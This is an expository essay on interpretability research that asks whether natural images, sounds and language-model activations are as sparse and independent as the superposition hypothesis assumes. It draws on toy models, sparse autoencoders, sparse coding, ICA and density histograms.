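# Whether natural data meets the sparsity assumptions of superposition

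## What the superposition hypothesis assumes about data

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, one per layer, and uses them to compute its output. Each list is called an activation vector and marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute and how, try to read facts about the input from these vectors, such as that the text is in French, that a word is a surname, or that a patch of an image contains a curve. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents.

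On the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in activation space. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", which suggests one direction for gender and another for royalty. If features are directions, an activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present.

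Single neurons (the individual units of a layer) often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more features than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. When a network reads one feature, other active features whose directions overlap with it introduce error, which is called interference.

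Overlapping features interfere seriously with each other only on inputs where both are active, so the amount of interference depends on the data. The superposition hypothesis is about networks, but it therefore also assumes something about the world, namely that any one image or sentence has only a few of the enormous number of properties it could have. A feature's density is the fraction of inputs on which it is active, and a feature with low density is called sparse. For language models, the inputs counted are tokens, the words or pieces of words into which text is split.

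### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that sparse data can lead a network to superpose its features. They trained very small networks on artificial inputs, so they knew exactly which features existed and how often each was active.

Each input is a vector x with n entries, one per feature. Feature xᵢ is zero with probability Sᵢ and otherwise takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1. Sᵢ is the feature's sparsity, and its density is therefore 1 − Sᵢ. In most of the experiments every feature has the same S. The network squeezes the n values into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to get them back:

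h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ that the network gives to feature i. To read the feature, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that stands in for how much a real task would depend on the feature:

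L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

When every feature is always active, a network trained to represent five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At S = 0.8, it stores four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At S = 0.9, it stores all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network stores only the m most important features in its m dimensions, however sparse the data.

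The reason shows up when Elhage and colleagues sort the loss by the number of features active at once:

L = Sⁿ L₀ + (1 − S) Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿ Lₙ

Here Lₖ collects the error on inputs with exactly k active features. As S approaches 1, the terms with two or more active features shrink fastest, and L₀ and L₁ dominate. L₀ is only a penalty on positive biases, so L₁ is the term that matters. When feature i alone is active, it produces two sorts of error, one in its own reading and one in the reading of each silent feature j:

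Iᵢ (xᵢ − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + bᵢ))²  and  Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ)²

The second expression is the interference. If Wᵢ and Wⱼ point away from each other, their dot product is negative, and the ReLU sets the false reading to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes false readings from small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the true readings a little. A network can therefore store extra features with almost no added error on inputs where only one feature is active. When several are active, the false readings add up and also corrupt the readings of the active features.

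For L₁ to dominate, the average number of active features, n(1 − S), has to be small, and a value of S close to 1 does not guarantee this. One of the experiments uses 400 features. At a density of 1%, an input would then have four active features on average. Only about 7% of inputs would have exactly one, and about 91% would have two or more. The argument still holds because the trained toy networks sort their features into small groups, and features in different groups do not overlap. A collision therefore requires two active features from the same group, which is much rarer than two active features anywhere.

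Elhage and colleagues also use a result from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to limit how many features a layer can hold. To recover n features of density p accurately, a network needs at least on the order of n·p·log(1/p) dimensions. For a given width, the number of features that fit therefore grows a little more slowly than 1/p as density falls. Halving the density of every feature nearly doubles the number that fit, and a tenfold error in density leads to a nearly tenfold error in the number of features a layer might hold.

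### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, which can be worked through by hand, has two equally important features, each with density p, and a single dimension to store them in. Elhage and colleagues compare a few natural arrangements, and the loss for each follows from their data model.

One option is for the two features to share the dimension in opposite directions, +1 and −1, with zero bias, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The network then reconstructs the first feature as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the second as ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If at most one feature is active, both reconstructions are exact. If both are active, the larger value is reconstructed as the difference between the two and the smaller as zero, so each reconstruction is off by the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average.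 Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

The other arrangement represents only one of the two features. The network reconstructs the first perfectly and uses its bias to output the second's average value, p/2, for every input. The loss is the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing is cheaper when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p is below 4/7.

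| Density p | Cost of sharing | Cost of keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

Even features active on half of all inputs do slightly better by sharing. The advantage becomes large only at lower densities, about ninefold at 10% and a hundredfold at 1%. The exact threshold of 4/7 deserves little weight, because it comes from comparing two fixed arrangements, and a trained network can adjust its weights and biases to do better than either. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases exactly. He found a third arrangement at low sparsity, in which both features point the same way and the network estimates each as the average of the two.

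The threshold also depends on the values that features take. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the same example with features that are either 0 or 1. When both features are active, h is zero and the network outputs zero for both. The expected squared error is then 2p² for sharing and p for dropping one feature and outputting zero for it, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. If the network can output the dropped feature's mean instead, as in the calculation above, this threshold falls to 1/3. Features with graded values can share at higher p because h still contains the difference between their values when both are active.

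Shi and colleagues also use their example to show what the ReLU contributes. The best linear readout of the shared dimension recovers half of each feature's variance at any density. With the ReLU, the share recovered is 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as p falls.

### Where the p² comes from

Sharing dimensions between features helps only because the error it causes falls with the square of the features' density, while the error from dropping a feature falls only in proportion to density. The square relies on the features being independent. Two independent features that are each active with probability p are both active with probability p × p, but dependent features can be active together far more often, or never.

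Let c be the probability that the second feature is active given that the first one is. Both are then active with probability pc, and sharing has a loss of pc/3. This loss is zero if the features never occur together. If they always do, c is 1 and the loss is p/3, which makes sharing worse than keeping one feature at every density. When features occur together more often than chance, McGrath's third arrangement, which reads each feature as the average of the two, also has a lower loss than keeping one feature. Its loss is p/3 − pc/4, so sharing along opposite directions beats it only when c is below 4/7.

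The 4/7 threshold therefore applies to c. The result could be written as a limit on density only because independence makes c equal to p. Two features that each appear on one input in ten thousand, but appear together two times out of three, gain nothing from this kind of sharing, because they collide often even though each is rare.

### The assumptions taken separately

The toy data therefore reflects several assumptions about the world, and real data could meet some but not others. Elhage and colleagues did not treat all of these assumptions the same way.

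"Toy Models of Superposition" argues that "in the natural world, many features seem to be sparse", meaning that they are rarely active. For example, most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head, and most tokens neither refer to Martin Luther King nor belong to a clause about music. The paper also cites classical work on vision and the statistics of natural images. Elsewhere it notes that language models know about people of modest prominence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one token in a million. These arguments are plausible, but they don't measure sparsity. The examples show that many sparse features exist, but there could be many dense ones too, and the paper lists estimating the sparsity of real models among its open questions.

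The data model allows each feature its own sparsity Sᵢ, but the experiments usually use a single S because it makes them easier to run and reason about. Even the paper's own examples can hardly have the same density, since one is a name that appears once in a million tokens and another is a clause about music. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues started with five features in two dimensions, all at a density of 5%, and varied the density of one. The other four moved away from that feature when it became denser and towards it when it became sparser. When it was about two and a half times sparser than the rest, the pentagon formed by the features collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the network dropped the rare feature. This complicates the claim that sparsity favours superposition. Low density across all features lets a network store more of them, but the network first drops a feature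 that is rarer than its competitors and no more important.

*Toy Models of Superposition* treats features as independent by default, but it relaxes this assumption more thoroughly, calling correlations essential for understanding superposition in the real world. It tests correlated sets, whose members are always active together but with unrelated values, and anticorrelated sets, in which at most one member is active at a time. The trained networks put anticorrelated features in opposite directions, as the calculation with c would suggest. They put correlated features at right angles where there was room. In one network with ten dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features, the members of each set were nearly at right angles to one another, and all the overlap was between the sets. With less room, correlated features lay side by side, and with still less they merged. With three correlated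 pairs in two dimensions, all six features kept their own directions at densities below about 5%. One pair merged between 5% and 15%, and all three had merged by about 25%. These sets are extreme cases. Real features mostly fall between always and never occurring together, and the paper leaves open how superposition changes across that range.

*Toy Models of Superposition* does not discuss its assumption that inputs are independent of one another. In real text, nearby tokens are related. For example, a token in the middle of a French paragraph usually follows another French token. This dependence would not change the toy network's best solution, because the loss is an average over inputs and their order does not affect it. It does matter for networks that can carry information from one token to the next, as language models do, and for anyone who estimates densities from a sample of neighbouring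 tokens.

*Toy Models of Superposition* argues that features are one-dimensional, meaning that each is a single number multiplying a single direction. It gives three reasons. A neuron that matches its input against a template naturally produces a number that rises with the quality of the match. A later neuron can pick out a direction in a single step, which it could not do with a more tangled code. Separate directions may also help a network generalise from less data. The paper constructs a nonlinear code that packs two numbers into one, but argues that large networks are unlikely to use such codes widely, partly because they would be hard to learn and the network would have to unpack them before computing with them. These arguments are based on what is convenient for a network, so they give less guidance about properties of the world that do not come as a single quantity, such as the orientation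 of an edge, which returns to its starting point after a full turn.

The authors also make a smaller assumption, that values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They call this choice arbitrary and remark that an exponential or power-law distribution would be just as natural. The gap between 4/7 and 1/3 in the two-feature case gives some idea of how much such a choice can change the results.

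### Measuring sparsity with a sparse autoencoder

The toy model computes activations from features specified in advance, but researchers studying a real network have only the activations and must infer the features from them. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.

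Bricken and colleagues describe the standard form. An encoder takes an activation vector h and computes a list of values f, with more entries than h has dimensions:

f = ReLU(E(h − c) + e)

A decoder then adds up the dictionary directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its value, to produce the reconstruction:

ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

E is a matrix of weights, c and e are biases, and each dᵢ has length 1. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

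|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with total activity and so drives most values to zero. The dictionary's entries are called latents rather than features because a latent may not match a feature of the network. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

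The penalty can also fall when the SAE underestimates every value, even if the same latents stay active. Several later designs, which Shi and colleagues review, therefore control activity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent during training and penalises the number of active latents directly.

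Two statistics describe the outcome. The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which its value is above zero. L0, which is unrelated to the loss term L₀ above, is the average number of latents active on a token. L0 equals the sum of all the densities, so 4,096 latents with an average density of 1% give an L0 of about 41. The same L0 can arise from thousands of equally rare latents or from a few that are nearly always active plus many that are hardly ever active, and these cases are quite different with respect to the toy model's assumptions.

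A latent's density is an imperfect measure of a concept's density, because the latent can activate on unrelated tokens and miss relevant ones. One of the latents that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens that activate it, 81% are Arabic. The share is 98% where the activation is high but only 25% where it is barely above zero, so counting every nonzero value includes a good deal of weak and doubtful activity. The latent also misses some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix meaning "the", which activates a different latent instead.

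A more basic difficulty is that SAEs are designed around the assumption being tested. Bricken and colleagues looked for a sparse decomposition because of a "long-standing hypothesis that many natural latent variables in the world are sparse". The SAE then returns a sparse decomposition because it is trained to produce one. A TopK SAE with k set to 50 has an L0 of 50 whether its input is a language model's activations or random noise. With the older sparsity penalty, L0 depends on the researcher's choice of λ. A low L0 therefore cannot by itself show that the network's own features are sparse.

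Accurate reconstruction at a low L0 is better evidence, since not every set of vectors allows it, but it needs a baseline for comparison. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE still returns a reconstruction when the real features violate its assumptions. The SAE may then split one feature across several latents, or learn different latents from one training run to the next. The survey also cites a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. These problems explain the interest in tests that vary the permitted L0, or that run the same SAE on data whose structure is known in advance.

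An SAE cannot so easily determine how activity divides among its latents. The penalty discourages every latent from activating, so a latent that is still active on a large share of tokens is more informative than one that is rarely active. Effects on the network's output are informative in another way, because the SAE has no access to them. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the language model became worse at predicting Arabic script. This links the latent to something the model uses, though a dense or many-sided feature could pass the same test after an SAE had split it into sparse pieces. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

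## Sparse structure in natural images and sounds

Elhage and colleagues drew on vision research much older than interpretability when they wrote that many natural features seem to be sparse. That research began with vision scientists asking why simple cells, neurons in the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond to bars and edges at one place, orientation and scale. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* tested whether a search for sparse descriptions of photographs would produce the same patterns without any information about neurons.

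### Learning a sparse code from photographs

Olshausen and Field treat a patch of an image as a weighted sum of small patterns of light and dark, which they call basis functions:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

I is the brightness at each pixel, φᵢ is a basis function, and the coefficient aᵢ is the amount of that basis function in the patch. This is the same picture as an activation vector built from feature directions, with pixels in place of neurons. The algorithm looks for basis functions and coefficients that minimise

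E = Σₓᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, as in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). But an SAE computes its latents in a single pass through an encoder, whereas Olshausen and Field solve for the best coefficients for each patch separately and allow them to be negative.

They tried three penalties S(x), |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and got similar results. All three are larger when activity is spread over many coefficients than when the same activity is concentrated in a few. For example, with log(1 + x²) and σ set to 1, two coefficients of 1 have a total penalty of 1.39, while a single coefficient of √2, with the same total squared size, has a penalty of 1.10.

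Olshausen and Field sought sparsity partly because they wanted the coefficients to be as close as possible to statistically independent, so that none carries information about the others. Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is. The sum of the coefficients' individual entropies equals the entropy of the whole set if the coefficients are independent, and exceeds it otherwise. If a code keeps all the information in the image, the entropy of the whole set stays fixed, so lowering the individual entropies reduces dependence. Sparsity lowers them because a coefficient that is nearly always close to zero has low entropy.

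Minimising E is equivalent to assuming that the coefficients are independent and that each follows a particular distribution. For the penalty log(1 + x²), this is the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. A good result from this method therefore cannot show that the coefficients of real images are independent.

Olshausen and Field first ran the algorithm on artificial images made of sparse pixels, sparse gratings or sparse, overlapping Gabor functions (short stretches of stripes that fade out at the edges), and it recovered the right components each time. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. The vast majority of the resulting patterns were localised and oriented, like short edges, and together they covered a range of positions, orientations and scales. On average, they were 1.3 times as long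 as they were wide, compared with about twice for simple cells. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, instead produces patterns that spread across the whole patch.

The algorithm can also learn more basis functions than the input has dimensions. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) focuses on this case, in which the basis functions must overlap. This case is the closest thing in vision research to superposition, because the pixel dimensions have to carry a larger number of coefficients.

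### Heavy tails and kurtosis

Researchers usually judge the sparsity of such a code from a histogram. The simplest version uses the outputs of a filter, which is a small grid of weights. Each output is the sum of the pixels in a patch, each multiplied by the weight at its position. If the weights sum to zero, a uniform patch gives an output of zero however bright it is. When such a filter slides across a photograph, most of its outputs are close to zero because most of the picture is sky, wall or blurred background. A few outputs, at sharp edges, are very large.

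A histogram of these outputs has a taller peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian (the bell curve) with the same variance. Heavier tails can make extreme values much more common. A value more than five standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 1.7 million draws from a Gaussian, but about once in 1,200 draws from a Laplace distribution, whose two sides fall off exponentially.

Kurtosis summarizes this in one number. Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, define it as the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. By this definition, a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 and a Laplace distribution has a kurtosis of 6. Other authors subtract 3, so that a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 0.

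Olshausen and Field obtained coefficients with a kurtosis of 20 and a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. The random basis functions they started from already gave coefficients with a kurtosis of 7.0. They attribute this to the penalty, which makes the coefficients sparser for any basis functions. The rise from 7.0 to 20 is therefore better evidence of sparse structure in images than the final value alone.

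Even a reliable kurtosis is a poor measure of density in the toy model's sense. A coefficient that is exactly zero 85% of the time and follows a Gaussian otherwise has a kurtosis of 20. A coefficient that follows a Student's t distribution with about 4.35 degrees of freedom has the same kurtosis but is practically never exactly zero.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) goes after independence more directly. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, describes it as learning a linear transformation whose components are maximally independent and non-Gaussian. The underlying model is

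x = Ms

where x is the observed patch, s is a list of independent sources and M is an invertible square matrix that mixes them. ICA tries to undo the mixing.

Lyu and Simoncelli describe a common two-step procedure. The first step, whitening, rotates and rescales the data until the components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Any further rotation leaves them uncorrelated, so correlations alone cannot determine the right one. The second step chooses the rotation that makes the components least dependent, which many algorithms do by looking for the least Gaussian outputs. This works because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian, so a mixture of sources looks more Gaussian than a single source.

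Bell and Sejnowski applied ICA to natural scenes in 1997 and, like Olshausen and Field, obtained oriented edge filters. Related methods also work on sound, as Bell and Sejnowski (1996) and Lewicki (2002) found. Schwartz and Simoncelli say in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control* (2001) that the filters learned from natural sounds each respond to a narrow band of frequencies for a short time, much like those in the early stages of hearing.

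Lyu and Simoncelli point out that ICA produces components for almost any data, and that it guarantees they are independent only if the data came from a linear mixture of independent sources. These results therefore may not confirm that natural scenes and sounds consist of sparse, independent parts, although many researchers took them as confirmation.

### Heavy tails from contrast alone

Baddeley found in 1996 that a wide variety of filters have heavy-tailed outputs on natural images, even filters with random weights that sum to zero, so an edge filter's heavy tails are weak evidence that edges are the right components. Baddeley's finding is one of the observations that Lyu and Simoncelli raise against the view that images are made of independent parts.

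The result also contradicts the ICA model. If a patch were a sum of independent sparse components, a random filter would respond to a mixture of them all, and its output would be nearly Gaussian. For example, if the filter mixes 225 independent components of equal variance in equal amounts, and each has a kurtosis of 20, the kurtosis of the output is 3 + 17/225, or about 3.08.

Lyu and Simoncelli tested this on blocks of 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 pixels from ten images. They transformed the blocks with ICA and measured the kurtosis of many random mixtures of the components. For comparison, they made an artificial version of the data in which the components really were independent. Kurtosis approached 3 in the artificial data as the blocks grew, but it was substantially higher in the real data at every block size.

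Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) ran a similar check in *Natural Image Coding in V1*. They shuffled each ICA coefficient separately among the patches, which preserves its histogram but breaks any link to the other coefficients. They then computed the outputs of random filters from the shuffled coefficients. These outputs were very close to Gaussian, whereas the same filters gave roughly Laplace-shaped outputs on the original patches. The heavy tails in the original outputs must therefore come from dependence among the ICA coefficients.

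Differences in contrast across an image can explain both the tails and the dependence. *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images* (Wainwright and Simoncelli, 1999) models filter outputs as Gaussian scale mixtures. Each output is the product of a Gaussian variable and a positive multiplier. The multiplier represents something like the local contrast, and neighbouring filters can share it.

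Variation in contrast alone can give filter outputs heavy tails. Suppose that the contrast z is 1 in nine places out of ten and 5 in the rest, and that two filters have outputs zu₁ and zu₂, where u₁ and u₂ are independent Gaussians with a variance of 1. Among places with the same contrast, both outputs are exactly Gaussian. Over the whole image, each output has a variance of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4. Its average fourth power is 3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 625) = 190.2, so its kurtosis is 190.2/3.4², or about 16.5.

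The two outputs are uncorrelated, because the sign of one doesn't help predict the sign of the other, but they are far from independent. If we call an output large when its size is above 5, each filter gives a large output in about 3.2% of places, almost all of them with high contrast. Where the first output is large, the second is large about 32% of the time. In the earlier two-feature calculation, this means that c (the chance that one is active given that the other is) is ten times the density p, so the two outputs are large together ten times as often as they would be if they were independent.

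High contrast is rare, so the example does contain something sparse, but this single property drives every filter at the same location. Superposition benefits from many rare properties that mostly occur at different times.

### Shared variance in real images and sounds

Schwartz and Simoncelli looked for this kind of dependence by applying pairs of filters to natural images and sounds. For each value of the first filter's output L₁, they plotted a histogram of the second filter's output L₂. If the outputs were independent, all these histograms would be the same. In fact their average stayed near zero whatever L₁ was, so the outputs were roughly uncorrelated, but they became wider as L₁ moved away from zero in either direction. Side by side, the histograms form a bow tie. Schwartz and Simoncelli model the pattern by letting the variance of one output grow with the square of the other:

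variance of L₂ given L₁ = w L₁² + σ²

The weight w is zero for an independent pair and increases with dependence. Schwartz and Simoncelli found the bow tie in a wide variety of images and sounds, even when the filters did not overlap or were optimised for independence. It was negligible when the input was white noise (random values with no structure), so the filters cannot be responsible for it.

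In *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization*, Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) give an intuitive reason why filter outputs depend on one another. An edge or a corner excites filters at several scales and orientations in the same place, and all their outputs grow with its contrast, so one large output makes large outputs nearby more likely. They add that images are not sums of independent patterns, since objects in front hide whatever is behind them. The dependence was strongest between filters with similar positions, orientations and scales.

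The dependence between outputs also fades with distance. Lyu and Simoncelli measured it with mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. For pairs of outputs a few pixels apart, PCA removed roughly 20% of the mutual information, and ICA removed no more than PCA did. They then tried radial Gaussianization, a nonlinear method that rescales the whitened outputs according to their joint size and so can remove the effect of a shared multiplier. It eliminated nearly all the mutual information for pairs closer than 16 pixels. Pairs more than about 32 pixels apart were already nearly independent, and the rescaling made them more dependent.

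In *Reducing statistical dependencies in natural signals using radial Gaussianization*, Lyu and Simoncelli (2009) repeated the test on ten recordings of animal calls and natural environments, using a filter centred on 3,078 Hz. Rescaling removed nearly all the dependence between outputs less than half a millisecond apart. Outputs more than about 2.5 milliseconds apart were roughly independent, and rescaling again made them more dependent.

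The independence assumption therefore fails badly for neighbouring filters but holds fairly well for distant ones. This pattern loosely resembles the correlated sets in the toy-model experiments, except that members of a correlated set always respond together and filters that share a contrast sometimes do not.

### How much independent components gain

Whitening and ICA both reduce dependence, so the value of ICA's edge filters depends on how much more of it ICA removes than whitening does. Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, measured this with multi-information, the sum of the outputs' individual entropies minus their joint entropy. On patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels, methods that remove correlations differed from one another by 5% or less, even though their filters had very different shapes. ICA's extra gain was always below 2%.

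Earlier studies had reported much larger gains, of about 20% for grey images and more than 100% for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues therefore used the colour photographs behind the largest of these figures to compare ICA with whitening followed by a random rotation. On grey patches of 7 by 7 pixels, whitening with a random rotation removed 3.13 bits of dependence per component relative to raw pixels. ICA removed a further 0.08 bits, or 2.39% of its total reduction. For colour patches the share was 3.20%, and results were similar for larger patches. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier figures or explain the difference, because the original estimation procedure was unclear. They published their own code and data.

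They also fitted a rival model in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its overall size, roughly its contrast, and not on its direction. This spherical model has just two parameters, while ICA fits an entire rotation. A model that describes new patches better can encode them in fewer bits. For grey images, random filters with independent outputs needed 1.94 bits per component, ICA 1.85 and the spherical model 1.65.

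The spherical model is only approximately right for whitened patches, because direction still matters, though a good deal less than overall contrast. If the model were exact, the patches would have no preferred directions, and edge filters would be no better than random ones. But when Lyu and Simoncelli compared random mixtures of ICA components, kurtosis varied more between mixtures than a perfectly spherical distribution would allow.

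### Replies to the measurements

A gain of 2% or 3% sounds negligible partly because it is measured against the total dependence between raw pixels, most of which comes from neighbouring pixels having similar brightness. Whitening removes this similarity, which reduces the dependence far more than anything else does. Lewicki and Olshausen had found an improvement of 15–20% for learned basis functions, but Eichhorn and colleagues note that the images in that study had already passed through a filter that removes much of the ordinary correlation. This left less to gain from whitening, so the same edge filters looked better.

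Eichhorn and colleagues take this objection seriously, since dependence beyond ordinary correlation can be crucial to what an image shows. One estimate they discuss puts the total amount of this dependence at a fifth of the ordinary correlation, while another puts it above the ordinary correlation. Still, the part that ICA captures does not seem to be the part that people notice, because patches generated from the ICA model looked no more like natural images than patches generated with random filters.

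A stronger reply is that Olshausen and Field did not use standard ICA. Their model allows more basis functions than dimensions and includes noise. Eichhorn and colleagues expected that such a model might fit images as well as the spherical one or better, though nobody had made the comparison. Olshausen and Field also had evidence in favor of the edge filters, since learning reduced the entropy of the coefficients from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. This larger reduction can't be compared with the 0.08 bits per component that ICA gained, because Olshausen and Field started from untrained basis functions in a code that discards some of the image, while Eichhorn and colleagues started from filters that had already removed all correlations.

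Most later work kept the filters and gave up the claim that their outputs are independent. In divisive normalisation, which Schwartz and Simoncelli use as a model of sensory neurons, each filter's squared output is divided by a weighted sum of its neighbours' squared outputs plus a constant. For a pair of filters this gives

R₂ = L₂² / (w L₁² + σ²)

The denominator is the variance that L₁ predicts for L₂, so the division cancels the bow tie. With weights fitted only to natural images and sounds, the model reproduced several nonlinear responses that other researchers had recorded from neurons in the visual cortex and the auditory nerve. Sinz and Bethge (2008) also found that this kind of contrast control can remove significant redundancy from images. Eichhorn and colleagues report preliminary results in which contrast control and oriented filters together gave an improvement of about 10%,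 and contrast control alone was only 2% worse.

Other researchers model the dependence itself. Portilla, Strela and colleagues (2003), in *Image denoising using scale mixtures of Gaussians in the wavelet domain*, use the shared multiplier to remove noise from photographs. A single multiplier for a whole neighbourhood is a crude assumption, and Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan, in *Assignment of Multiplicative Mixtures in Natural Images*, develop a way to infer which filters share one. *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels* (2005) applies ICA to the outputs of model neurons rather than to the image itself. These neurons respond to an edge regardless of its exact position, and the components ICA finds are groups of them that are active together along a straight line. So some of the dependence between small edges comes from longer contours,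 which a richer set of features could represent directly.

The sparse-parts view could still be consistent with this last result. Two filters may be dependent because both respond to a larger pattern that the model has no component for, and adding that component might make what remains more independent. Contrast is harder to handle this way because it multiplies the other components instead of adding to them.

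### Small coefficients are not zeros

The toy model sets each feature to exactly zero with probability S, an assumption the vision research does not test directly. The learning methods do not require exact zeros. The penalty in Olshausen and Field's main experiment, log(1 + x²), is flat at zero, so it shrinks small coefficients but barely changes those already close to zero, generally leaving them slightly above or below it. The |x| penalty gave otherwise similar results but can produce exact zeros, so those zeros come from the choice of penalty.

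The histograms suggest that small coefficients matter. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted their coefficients with a family of curves in which an exponent of 2 gives a Gaussian, 1 gives a Laplace distribution, and lower values give heavier tails. For grey images, the average exponent was 1.01 for random filters and 0.84 for ICA, so ICA coefficients are only somewhat sparser than a Laplace distribution. Under a Laplace distribution, the largest 10% of coefficients account for about 60% of the total squared size, and the largest third account for about 90%. Under a Gaussian, reaching 90% takes the largest 45%. In the toy model, a feature with a density of 10% is nonzero on only a tenth of inputs, which therefore account for all of its squared size.

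The density of an edge in natural images depends on the threshold that separates a faint edge from no edge, and any such threshold is partly arbitrary. The many values below it would still cause interference in a network that stored these coefficients in superposition. A bias can suppress the resulting false readings, as it does in the toy model, but it also removes faint edges that are really there. There is strong evidence that the coefficients of natural images and sounds are heavy-tailed, at least for small filters and narrow frequency bands. The same data provide no evidence for exact zeros, and they show that filters applied to the same location are not independent.

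## How often features are active in language models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) set most of their latents to exactly zero on any given token, so researchers can measure a latent's density by counting the tokens on which it is nonzero. By contrast, the image measurements had no natural cutoff between a faint edge and no edge.

### Density histograms

To make a density histogram, researchers run a language model and its SAE over a large sample of text and count the tokens on which each latent is above zero. They divide each count by the total number of tokens to get the latent's density, then plot how many latents fall into each range of density. The horizontal axis is logarithmic because densities run from above 10% to below one in a million, and on a linear axis nearly all the latents would fall in the first bar.

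The same counts can also go into a rank plot, which sorts the latents from most to least active and shows density against rank, with both axes logarithmic. If density falls as a power of rank i,

pᵢ ∝ 1/iˢ

the points lie on a straight line with slope −s. The case s = 1 is called Zipf's law, under which the hundredth latent is a hundredth as active as the first.

Under Zipf's law, ten times as many latents have a density above 0.01% as above 0.1%, so the bars of the histogram grow tenfold with each tenfold drop in density. Under a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of density follows a bell curve, the histogram has a peak instead.

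### What the counts can miss

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. These dead latents have a density of zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot show, so a histogram may leave out most of a dictionary. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4.

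A small token sample also makes a histogram unreliable for rare latents. In a sample of N tokens, a latent with density p activates about Np times, and if its activations are independent, the sample misses it with probability e^(−Np). A latent that is active on one token in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being missed in a sample of 100,000 tokens. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) scans 16 million tokens with a dictionary of 2 million latents and samples mainly from latents that activate at least 20 times. That threshold is about 1.25 activations per million tokens, and the counting error there is still around 22%. The error is larger if activations cluster in a few documents.

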